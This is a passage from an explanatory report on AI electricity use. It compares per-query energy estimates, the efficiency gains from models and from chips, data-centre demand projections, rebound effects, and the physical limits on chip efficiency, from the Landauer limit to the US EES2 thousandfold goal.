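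This split is very rough, and some evidence suggests that the correction was larger. Oviedo and colleagues criticize the 2.9 Wh estimate for ignoring batching and other standard techniques. They also compare two measurements of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, adjusted to the same number format. A benchmark that handled one query at a time gave 1.01 Wh, and a test closer to commercial conditions gave 0.05 Wh. This 20-fold difference involved no technical progress, so better assumptions alone could explain the whole drop from 3 Wh to 0.3 Wh.

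Google's median prompt, however, used about 8 Wh in May 2024, so the 2.9 Wh estimate was not obviously too high for every chatbot of the time. Google also used one method throughout, so its 33-fold fall is better evidence of real improvement than a comparison of estimates by different people. But its starting point may reflect the model Google was using more than the industry as a whole.

| Estimate | Energy per text query | Basis |
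|---|---|---|
| De Vries, 2023 | 2.9 Wh | Calculation without batching |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 0.3 Wh | Calculation for a 500-token answer |
| OpenAI's Sam Altman, 2025 | 0.34 Wh | Company statement without a method |
| Elsworth and colleagues, 2025 | 0.24 Wh | Measurement, including idle machines and overhead |
| Oviedo and colleagues, 2025 | 0.31 Wh | Calculation for busy servers, including overhead |
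| Epoch AI, 2026 | 0.6 Wh | Estimate that includes a share of the energy for developing the model |

The figure in the last row comes from Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). It is twice Epoch AI's earlier figure, but it also covers model development, so the difference does not show that chatbots became less efficient.

### Better chips or better models?

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried to separate the gains from models and the gains from chips. They tested models small enough to run on a personal computer and measured "intelligence per watt", the share of questions a model answers correctly divided by the power it draws. From 2023 to 2025, intelligence per watt rose 5.3-fold for the best combination of model and chip. They attribute a factor of 3.1 to the models and 1.7 to the chips.

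This metric divides by power, not energy, so it doesn't reflect how quickly a task finishes. Electricity use depends on energy, and the gain per joule was 18-fold. Models contribute a factor of 3.1 by either measure, but the chips' factor is higher per joule, at 5.9, because newer chips also answer faster.

| Metric | Total gain | From models | From chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers per watt | 5.3-fold | 3.1 | 1.7 |
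| Correct answers per joule | 18-fold | 3.1 | 5.9 |

The models' factor of 3.1 is the rise in accuracy, from 23.2% of questions to 71.3%. It doesn't measure whether a newer model used less energy for the same answer. In the per-watt comparison, any energy saved by a sparser model would count as a gain from the chip.

The chips' share of the gain also covers more than two years of progress. The 2023 combination used an NVIDIA workstation card whose data sheet dates from 2019, and the 2025 one used an Apple chip from 2024. A 5.9-fold gain over about five years is a doubling about every two years, close to other estimates for AI hardware.

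Google attributes nearly all of the efficiency gain to its models, while the per-joule split here attributes more of it to chips. Both can be right. Within one year, Google changed its models radically but could change its stock of chips only gradually. Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared chips several years apart. They ran one query at a time, so their main results leave out the gains from batching, and they counted only the accelerator's power.

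### Tenfold a year, but for the same task

In the IEA report *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, Spencer and Singh (2026) write that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, a rate they call unprecedented in the history of energy.

Two of the rates they give explain only part of the improvement. The computing needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year, and the efficiency of leading AI chips has grown 30–40% a year. Together they give a nearly fourfold annual gain, so batching, scheduling and other software would have to contribute another factor of 2.5 or more. Google's experience shows that this is possible for simple text prompts, but not that the average AI task improved as fast.

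The average task is also changing. According to the report, generating a high-resolution image can take ten times as much energy as a short text answer, and generating a video hundreds or thousands of times as much. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Agents call a model repeatedly as they plan and carry out a job. The IEA estimates that, for one mid-sized model, the chips alone use 0.05 Wh for a text answer and about 50 Wh for an agent task with reasoning.

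Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a query with a 5,000-token answer uses 3.91 Wh, about 13 times as much as an ordinary one. If 10% of a billion daily queries were that long, total energy use would rise from 0.7 to 1.7 gigawatt-hours a day. Making every query about twice as efficient would bring it back to 0.8. They think that improvements already in sight could eventually cut energy use per query by a factor of 8 to 20, but longer answers would use up much of any saving if people keep asking for them.

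Some real use takes even more energy per prompt. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, an unusually heavy user, analysed eight weeks of personal work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Hausfather's 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and used about 170 kilowatt-hours. That is about 150 Wh per prompt, or roughly 600 times Google's median. The token counts come from complete logs, but Anthropic does not publish the energy used per token, so the total could be between 70 and 330 kilowatt-hours.

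At that ratio, total energy use would double if one chatbot prompt in 600 became an agent task. About 96% of the tokens came from the agent rereading its own earlier work, which takes much less energy per token than reading new text. An agent that writes and tests a program does far more than a chatbot that answers a question, so its higher energy use doesn't mean AI has become less efficient. But because prompts can differ this much, "energy per prompt" is nearly useless for estimating total energy use.

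Ordinary chatbot use is too small to account for the electricity that AI companies want. Spencer and Singh consider 10 billion queries a day, roughly the number of internet searches worldwide, at a generous 1 Wh each. These queries would use about 3.6 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, less than 1% of what all data centres use. Most of the planned growth must come from training, video, agents and business software.

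### Why the largest machines need more power

The largest AI machines show how demand for computing can outrun efficiency. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and fitted trends to those that ranked among the ten fastest when they started up. Performance in 16-bit arithmetic grew 2.5-fold a year, because companies used 1.6 times as many chips each year and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. Operations per joule grew 1.34-fold a year, so power should have grown by:

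2.5 ÷ 1.34 = 1.87 times a year

The top AI system's power has doubled about every 13 months. A separate fit to the power data gives growth by a factor of 2.0 a year, with a 90% range of 1.6 to 2.2. The top system's power rose from 13 megawatts in 2019, for Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, to about 300 megawatts in March 2025, for xAI's Colossus.

Efficiency improved 1.34-fold a year, doubling every 2.4 years. It would have had to double every nine months to keep power constant. Even if efficiency had improved at the original pace of Koomey's law, power would have grown about 60% a year.

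Pilz and colleagues used theoretical peak speeds and peak power, some of it estimated, so their figures reflect the grid connection a machine needs, not its yearly electricity use. Their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. They also keep the number format fixed at 16 bits, which leaves out the savings from the partial move to 8-bit training.

Growth has since become slightly faster among the largest data centres. Epoch AI reports that the record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. All the world's AI data centres together had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025.

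### The totals

The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose 50%. Electricity demand from all users grew only 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

These figures allow a rough check on the tenfold fall. If energy per task had fallen tenfold across all AI work while electricity use rose 1.5-fold, AI-focused centres would have done 15 times as much work, measured in tasks like those of the year before. The major AI companies reported only three times as many active users, so each user would have accounted for about five times as much work, through more requests or requests that needed more computation. The real figure is uncertain because these centres also train models and the tenfold rate may not apply to everything they do.

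The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, around 3% of the world total. Their electricity use would grow by about 14% a year, slightly slower than in 2025.

| | 2025 | 2030 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres | About 155 TWh | About 465 TWh | 3 times |
| Other data centres | About 330 TWh | About 485 TWh | 1.5 times |
| Total | 485 TWh | 950 TWh | 2 times |

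The split for 2025 follows from the IEA's statement that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will triple. On these figures, about a third of the growth comes from other data centres, so even a sharp fall in energy per AI task would not reduce that part.

The IEA's projection, like Berkeley Lab's forecast for the United States, is based mainly on expected server shipments. Shortages of memory chips, transformers and grid connections limit growth until about 2030, and the IEA thinks demand could exceed its central projection after that.

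### Does efficiency cause the extra demand?

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find new uses for cheaper power. The Jevons paradox is the general claim that an efficiency gain can increase the total use of a resource. Rebound is a milder version of the same effect. If AI becomes twice as efficient and demand rises 50% as a result, electricity use falls 25% instead of 50%. If demand more than doubles, electricity use rises.

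Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, argue that the debate over AI's environmental impact has neglected rebound effects. Spencer and Singh go further and write that efficiency gains are already leading more people to use AI, by making it cheaper and more capable. The Climate Brink article also calls the current growth an example of the Jevons paradox. Hausfather notes that AI's electricity use has risen even though NVIDIA's chips do about 150 times as much arithmetic per joule as in 2016, including gains from smaller number formats.

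That history rules out the idea that efficiency gains automatically reduce electricity use. It doesn't show that the gains caused the increase, because AI models also became much more useful over the same years and investors put far more money into them. People might have wanted nearly as much AI at a higher price.

Koomey calls the paradox "fallacious" in a short note on a PBS programme about data centres, for which he and Eric Masanet gave interviews. He criticizes the programme for highlighting the paradox but gives no argument against it in the note. The blogger Andy Masley discusses a different claim, in which the causality is reversed: growth lowers the energy per prompt because companies meet demand by building new, more efficient data centres.

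Whether rebound can raise total electricity use depends on how much an efficiency gain lowers the price of computing. Ostrovsky notes that energy costs little compared with AI hardware. If electricity makes up 10% of the cost of an AI service, a chip that uses half the energy but is otherwise the same lowers that cost by only 5%. Electricity use would then rise only if the 5% price cut more than doubled demand, which seems very unlikely.

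Using a smaller model or a larger batch saves chips as well as electricity. If it halves the need for both, the cost of an answer also roughly halves. Electricity use then rises if halving the price more than doubles demand, which is plausible for a new and useful technology. The case for the paradox is therefore stronger for software improvements, which also produced most of Google's recent gains, than for the hardware trend that Koomey's law describes.

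Spencer and Singh cite estimates that memory makers can supply enough memory for at most 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. If AI companies buy every chip they can get, the supply of chips largely determines their electricity use. More efficient models then produce more answers from the same electricity. In the longer term, cheaper answers could still raise electricity use by making it profitable to build more chip factories and data centres.

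To separate the demand that efficiency causes from the demand that would have come anyway, researchers need cases where the price changes but the quality does not. One test would be to track usage when a company cuts the price of an unchanged model. Customers who pay per token would see the cut and subscribers who pay a flat fee would not, so comparing how usage changes in the two groups would show the effect of price. Tracking usage when a company releases a better model at the same price would show how much demand comes from new abilities, though the company might not have been able to offer that model at that price without earlier efficiency gains.

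Prices are less useful for studying free services, which more than 90% of American AI users rely on. Free users pay nothing, so a drop in the company's cost per query can increase use only if the company responds, for example by raising usage limits or adding AI answers to every search. Researchers would need to know whether the company would have made those changes at the old cost.

Between 2010 and 2018, data centres did 6.5 times as much computing with only 6% more electricity, so large efficiency gains do not have to come with large increases in electricity use. But these totals don't show how much electricity the gains saved, because that depends on why people wanted the extra computing. If they wanted all of it only because computing had become cheaper, rebound cancelled the entire saving. If they would have wanted it anyway, efficiency prevented a roughly sixfold increase in electricity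 use.

Better data on current use would help. According to Spencer and Singh, no company that has published per-query energy figures has said how it will divide its planned capacity among text answers, training, video and agents.

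## How much further can efficiency rise?

Ordinary silicon chips could probably become about 100 times as efficient as the best AI accelerators of 2026, though that estimate could easily be off by a factor of five either way. At recent rates of progress, they would reach this ceiling in the 2040s. The thermodynamic limit is much higher and applies only to computers that erase information.

### The Landauer limit

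In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat. A box containing a single gas molecule shows where the minimum comes from. A partition divides the box in two, and the molecule is in the left half for a 0 and the right half for a 1. To erase the bit, an operator has to get the molecule into the left half without knowing where it started. The operator removes the partition and slowly pushes a piston from the right end to the middle.

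A single molecule at temperature T in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT ÷ V, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The work needed to halve the volume is the sum of pressure times change in volume:

work = ∫ (kT ÷ V) dV = kT ln 2

The molecule's energy depends only on its temperature, which stays the same, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the heat comes to 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One kilowatt-hour can therefore erase at most about 1.25 × 10²⁷ bits. NVIDIA's Rubin chip uses about 18 million times the Landauer limit for a single four-bit operation.

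Experimenters have come close to the limit with single bits. In 2016, physicists flipped a tiny magnetic bit using less than 50% more energy than the limit. But the limit applies only to very slow erasure, and faster erasure takes extra energy in inverse proportion to the time allowed.

Cooling the computer doesn't avoid the limit either. The minimum heat per erased bit falls with temperature, but a refrigerator needs energy to pump that heat out into the room. Even with a perfect refrigerator, the total energy per erased bit is still at least kT ln 2, where T is the temperature of the room.

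Computing can in principle use less energy than this limit, because not every operation erases a bit. An AND gate takes two bits and gives a 1 only if both are 1. Three different inputs produce a 0, so the gate loses information. A controlled NOT gate keeps the first bit and flips the second if the first is 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits, so it loses no information. Reversible computing uses only gates that lose no information. A reversible computer keeps its intermediate results until it has copied the answer, then clears them by running the calculation backwards, which erases nothing. In principle, it has no minimum energy per operation.

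### Why the predicted dates differ

Popular accounts give 2048 or about 2080 as the year when computers will reach the Landauer limit. Both dates come from the same formula:

years left = doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ current efficiency)

The earlier date is based on the old doubling time of 1.57 years and a 2011 starting point, which leaves 23.6 doublings, or a 12-million-fold gain. The later date is based on a doubling time of 2.6 years and starts from the best supercomputer of 2022, which leaves 22.3 doublings, or a five-million-fold gain. Because the remaining gains are similar, most of the gap between the dates comes from the doubling times and starting years. With a doubling time of 1.57 years, the second calculation would give 2057.

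Both dates also depend on how many bits a computer erases per operation, and there is no standard figure for that. The table starts from KAIROS, the most efficient supercomputer of 2026, which does about 73 billion 64-bit operations per joule.

| Bits erased per operation | Doublings left | Limit reached, doubling every 1.57 years | Limit reached, doubling every 2.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 2076 | 2110 |
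| 1,000 | 22 | 2061 | 2084 |
| 100,000 | 16 | 2050 | 2066 |

Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, puts the date at around 2050 on the original trend but expects it to come later, because each year's improvement is smaller than the last. Zhang fits the logarithm of efficiency to a curve of the form t ÷ ln t, with t counted from 1943. This curve bends too gently to match the record, since its slope falls only about 23% between 1960 and 2026, while the measured pace fell by about 40% around 2000. Zhang also reports that Koomey thinks human cleverness, rather than physics, limits the trend. That can be true for a few more decades, but not indefinitely for computers that erase bits.

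### Feynman's hundred-billionfold

According to Koomey and colleagues, the physicist Richard Feynman estimated in 1985 that computers that use electrons for switching could improve by a factor of up to 10¹¹ over the technology of the time. The power a transistor uses depends on its length, how often electrons collide on their way through it, and how many electrons it contains. Shrinking the transistor reduces all three.

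By 2009, efficiency had risen by a factor of about 4 × 10⁴, which left:

10¹¹ ÷ (4 × 10⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶, or about 21 doublings

These doublings would take 33 years, until about 2042, at a rate of one every 1.57 years. At one every 2.6 years, the rate Koomey found for the period after 2000, they would take 55 years, until about 2064. If the slower rate has held since 2009, efficiency has doubled six or seven times since then, and about 15 doublings remain.

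This calculation treats a whole computer as if it were a collection of switches. Feynman's estimate is for the energy of switching, but the gain of 4 × 10⁴ was measured on complete machines, which also use energy to move data and run disks and fans.

### A nearer ceiling for silicon chips

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient ordinary chips can become. By "ordinary" they mean chips that are digital, represent data by electric charge, keep memory separate from logic, and turn nearly all of their switching energy into heat. Their model adds the energy of the transistors and the wires for one four-bit operation:

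energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

They left out leakage because modern transistor designs leak so little that it hardly affects the result. Each of the other inputs has a wide range:

| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Landauer limit plus a margin for reliability |
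| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | Circuit for a four-bit multiplier |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | At least one wire for each switch |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | Today's value, or a tenth of it |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the spacing between transistor gates |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Lowest practical level, and an industry projection |

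The reliability margin is necessary because heat makes bits flip at random. The chance that thermal motion carries a bit over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT). For a barrier of kT ln 2, the chance is one in two, so the bit would be useless. The chance falls to about one in 1,400 at 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules and is negligible at 10⁻¹⁸ joules.

Ho and colleagues base the number of switches per operation on a multiplier with 368 transistors, which they round down to 300 because designers can usually simplify a complete circuit. Their lower figure of 30 assumes that a tenth of the transistors switch in any one operation. Their upper figure assumes that there are ten times as many transistors, to allow for control circuits, and that all of them switch. NVIDIA's H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it does per clock cycle, though many of them serve other purposes.

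With each input at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the two parts are almost equal:

- transistors: 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ × 300 = 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules
- wires: 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ × 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ × 300 × 0.06 = 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules

With both parts at their middle values, the limit is about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew thousands of random combinations from the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their figure is lower because in most combinations one of the two parts is well above its middle value and makes up most of the total. Their estimate is equivalent to about 0.2 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) per operation, still about 74,000 times the Landauer limit for one bit.

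To compare this with the H100, the paper divides the ceiling by 16, because a 16-bit multiplier needs about 16 times the circuitry of a four-bit one. That gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 does 1.4 × 10¹², so the remaining possible gain was about 207-fold. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the range within one standard deviation either way is about 40- to 1,000-fold.

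### How much of the margin is left

The table applies the same method to later chips, dividing the ceiling for each number format by the chip's rated efficiency. The figures for AMD's MI455X come from TechRadar's *Same compute, fewer resources*, which reports that the chip does arithmetic at 7.7 to 15.4 times the speed of AMD's 2024 baseline chip and uses three times the power. The calculation takes the lower multiple as the 8-bit speed and the higher one as the 4-bit.

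| Chip | Gain left in FP16 | Gain left in FP8 | Gain left in FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 210-fold | 420-fold | – |
| GB200 (2024) | 140-fold | 280-fold | 560-fold |
| MI455X (2026) | – | 130-fold | 260-fold |
| Rubin at 1,800 W (2026) | 130-fold | 120-fold | 240-fold |

Since the H100, chips have become 3.4 times as efficient in FP8, the format that designers improved most consistently. This gain used up 1.8 of the original 8.7 doublings.

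The remaining gain tends to be larger in formats with fewer bits because, in the model, halving the bits cuts the energy per operation to a quarter, whereas on real chips it usually only doubles the speed. The model's rule suits multipliers but not data movement. If energy fell only in proportion to the number of bits throughout, the H100's remaining gain in FP16 would have been 830-fold instead of 207-fold.

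The next table shows when chips would reach the ceiling, starting from Rubin's 120-fold margin in FP8. The outer columns use ceilings one standard deviation below and above the central estimate.

| Doubling time | Low ceiling | Central ceiling | High ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 years (leading AI chips, Epoch AI) | 2035 | 2040 | 2044 |
| 2.6 years (close to recent FP8 progress) | 2038 | 2044 | 2050 |
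| 3.0 years (32-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI) | 2040 | 2047 | 2054 |

The true dates will probably be later, because the last improvements before a limit are usually the hardest. To reach the central estimate, for example, engineers would have to run chips at around a quarter of a volt, but leakage has kept voltages from falling much for two decades.

Some published limits leave much less room for improvement. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* puts the floor for conventional chips at around 100 femtojoules per operation, but Ho and colleagues, one of the two sources it cites, give a central estimate of 0.2 femtojoules for four-bit arithmetic and 3.4 for 16-bit. Rubin already uses about 52 femtojoules per operation in FP4, so 100 cannot be a general floor.

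Some industry targets also appear to exceed the ceiling. S&P Global's *AI won't solve its own energy problem* (2026) reports that Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, now aims for a 10,000-fold gain in performance per watt by 2040, up from the 1,000-fold target it set in 2018. NVIDIA's V100, a leading AI chip at that time, did about 0.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, roughly 1/700 of the central ceiling. If the new target also counts from 2018, it is well above what the model allows, and Applied Materials would need fewer bits per number, better software or a different kind of chip to reach it.

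### Why moving data costs more than computing

Ho and colleagues count only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit. A real chip also has to fetch its data from further away, and they list typical energy costs for doing so:

| Action | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit floating-point operation | about 0.15 picojoules |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 0.6 picojoules |
| Reading one bit from main memory | about 5 picojoules |
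| Sending one bit to another chip | 1 to 10 picojoules |

At 5 picojoules per bit, reading a 16-bit number from main memory takes 80 picojoules, about as much energy as 530 operations. A program has to use each number hundreds of times before arithmetic dominates its energy use. Large matrix multiplications can reuse numbers this much, but a chatbot answering one user at a time cannot.

Smaller transistors need less energy because they have less capacitance. A wire's capacitance per metre depends mainly on its proportions, such as the ratio of its width to the gap beside it. If engineers shrink the width and the gap together, the capacitance per metre hardly changes. It stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. At 0.7 volts, charging a one-centimetre wire takes:

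½ × 2 × 10⁻¹² × 0.7² = 0.5 picojoules

That is close to the figure in the table for sending a bit across a chip. Wires between neighbouring transistors get shorter as the transistors shrink, but a wire that crosses the chip does not get shorter if the chip stays the same size.

Thinner wires also have more resistance, which slows the signal. Halving both the width and the height of a wire quadruples its resistance per metre. Better insulation can help only a little, because even a vacuum would only reduce the capacitance to a quarter of what it is with a standard glass insulator. Shalf (2025), in *Codesign for Energy Efficient Computing*, concludes that moving data is starting to use more energy than computing on it. The neuromorphic survey cites an estimate that the brain's grey matter also uses more power for communication than for computation, by a factor of about 35.

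### Stacked memory and optical links

Engineers can shorten the wires by stacking memory on top of processors. In slides on its efficiency programme, the U.S. Department of Energy (2023) states that bonding chips directly face to face can make the connections between them three times as efficient and fit 15 times as many into the same area. If connections use half of a system's energy, a threefold improvement makes the whole system 1.5 times as efficient. But stacking makes cooling harder, because heat from the lower layers has to pass through the upper ones. Shalf describes a concept with 1,000 layers, about 20 times the current number, but it is far from a product.

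Optical links replace electrical signals with light. They use energy mainly at the two ends, where devices convert the signal to light and back, so they save the most over long distances. They become more useful as chips exchange more data. At three picojoules per bit, a chip that sends and receives 100 terabits a second uses 300 watts for communication alone, as much as the whole V100. Optical links can reduce this power, but not the energy used by the short wires inside an arithmetic unit, which account for half the energy in the model's central case.

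### Neuromorphic and reversible chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by keeping memory next to the circuits that use it and by using artificial neurons that send brief signals, called spikes, only when there is something to pass on. Some also calculate inside the memory, using a grid of wires that stores each number as the conductance of a memory cell at a crossing. When the chip applies voltages to the rows, the current through each cell equals voltage times conductance, and the currents add up along the columns. The grid can therefore multiply a matrix of stored numbers by the input voltages without moving the stored numbers.

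The efficiency figures so far are good but not dramatic. The survey compares several research chips with the H100:

| Chip | Operations per joule | Speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Loihi 2 | 15 trillion | 33.9 trillion per second | 2.3 W |
| SpiNNaker2 | 6.4 trillion | 4.6 trillion per second | 0.7 W |
| IBM HERMES (calculates in memory) | 2.5 to 9.8 trillion | 16 to 63 trillion per second | 6.5 W |
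| NVIDIA H100 | 5.65 trillion | 3,958 trillion per second | 700 W |

The H100's speed in this table assumes sparsity, and without it the chip does about 2.8 trillion operations per joule. Even so, Loihi 2 has little efficiency advantage over newer accelerators such as Rubin, which does 9.7 trillion operations per joule in FP8 and 19.4 trillion in FP4. The comparison is inexact because an operation on a spiking chip is not quite equivalent to one on an accelerator. SpiNNaker2's result is more encouraging, because its manufacturing technology is several generations older than the H100's.

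Matching one H100 would take about 117 Loihi 2 chips, which would draw about 260 watts in total, not counting the links between them. According to the survey, spiking networks are hard to train and have immature software, and memory cells like those in HERMES vary too much from one to the next. The survey concludes that neuromorphic chips are likely to be most useful in sensors, drones and robots, and that large-scale use in data centres is unlikely in the near term.

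Reversible chips could save more in theory, by charging their wires gradually. If the voltage rises over a time τ, the heat is roughly:

heat = CV² × (RC ÷ τ)

R is the resistance of the circuit, and RC is its response time. If τ is 20 times RC, the heat is a twentieth of CV², or a tenth of the ½CV² that an ordinary chip loses. The power supply has to recover the rest when the wire discharges. But the circuit is much slower, so the same work takes more chips, and their transistors leak for longer during each operation.

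Reversible logic alone does not save energy, because a circuit can preserve all its information and still waste heat in its wires. Ho and colleagues write that gradual charging is very hard to build into digital chips and would require a substantial redesign. Accelerators now in use do not work this way, so forecasters have no measured trend to extend.

### Better software

In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), Charles Leiserson, Neil Thompson and colleagues argue that future gains will come mainly from software, algorithms and simpler hardware. The title refers to Feynman's 1959 lecture about making things smaller, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". Programmers often write code that is quick to develop but slow to run. They can make it faster by removing unnecessary work and adapting it to the parallel processors it runs on.

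New algorithms can save even more. For the maximum-flow problem, which involves finding the most traffic a network can carry, algorithms have improved almost as much as hardware since the late 1970s. Most problems have gained less. Zhang cites a study in which nearly half of the algorithms had not improved at all, and only 14% had improved faster than Moore's law. Leiserson and colleagues expect progress to be uneven and sporadic, with diminishing returns on each problem.

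Simpler hardware, unlike better software, can also raise computations per kilowatt-hour. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) also sees opportunities in better software and design, but is more hopeful than Leiserson and colleagues about making switches smaller. Koomey adds that companies will have to change how they are organized and make money, as well as their technology.

### The US goal of a thousandfold gain

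In 2022 the US Department of Energy set a goal, under its Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades (EES2) programme, of doubling the energy efficiency of microelectronics every two years for two decades. That is ten doublings, or about a 1,000-fold gain. The department's *Department of Energy Announces Pledges from 21 Organizations* (2022) presents the goal as a return to the industry's earlier pace. SLAC's *EES2 Pledge*, which participants sign, sets the deadline at 2040, which would require a doubling every 1.8 years from 2022.

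The department's draft plan, *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap* (Kaarsberg and Shankar, 2024), measures energy per bit, per instruction and per application, so better software can count towards the goal. It describes technologies that could be 10, 100 or 1,000 times as efficient as those they replace, but states that none alone could achieve the goal for the whole industry.

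The model by Ho and colleagues supports that last point. A 1,000-fold gain over the H100 would be at the very top of its one-standard-deviation range for ordinary chips. The goal required a fourfold gain from 2022 to 2026, but FP8 efficiency rose 2.7- to 3.4-fold from the H100 to Rubin, depending on Rubin's power setting. AI chips are therefore somewhat behind schedule if the number format stays fixed, but ahead if the move to FP4 counts.

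The programme is still growing. According to the draft plan, 65 outside organizations had signed the pledge by 2024. SLAC's *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades (EES2) Initiative* (2026), the agenda for a meeting at Stanford on 22 September 2026, announced new signings that would bring the total to 100. It listed the department's under secretary for science and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as speakers.

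The programme's long-term support is less certain. The EFI Foundation (2026) reports that the department removed the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy, which published the draft plan, from its organization chart. Congress still gave the office more than $3.1 billion for fiscal year 2026. Companies that sign the pledge commit to cooperate on research and planning, but not to reach any particular level of efficiency in their own products.
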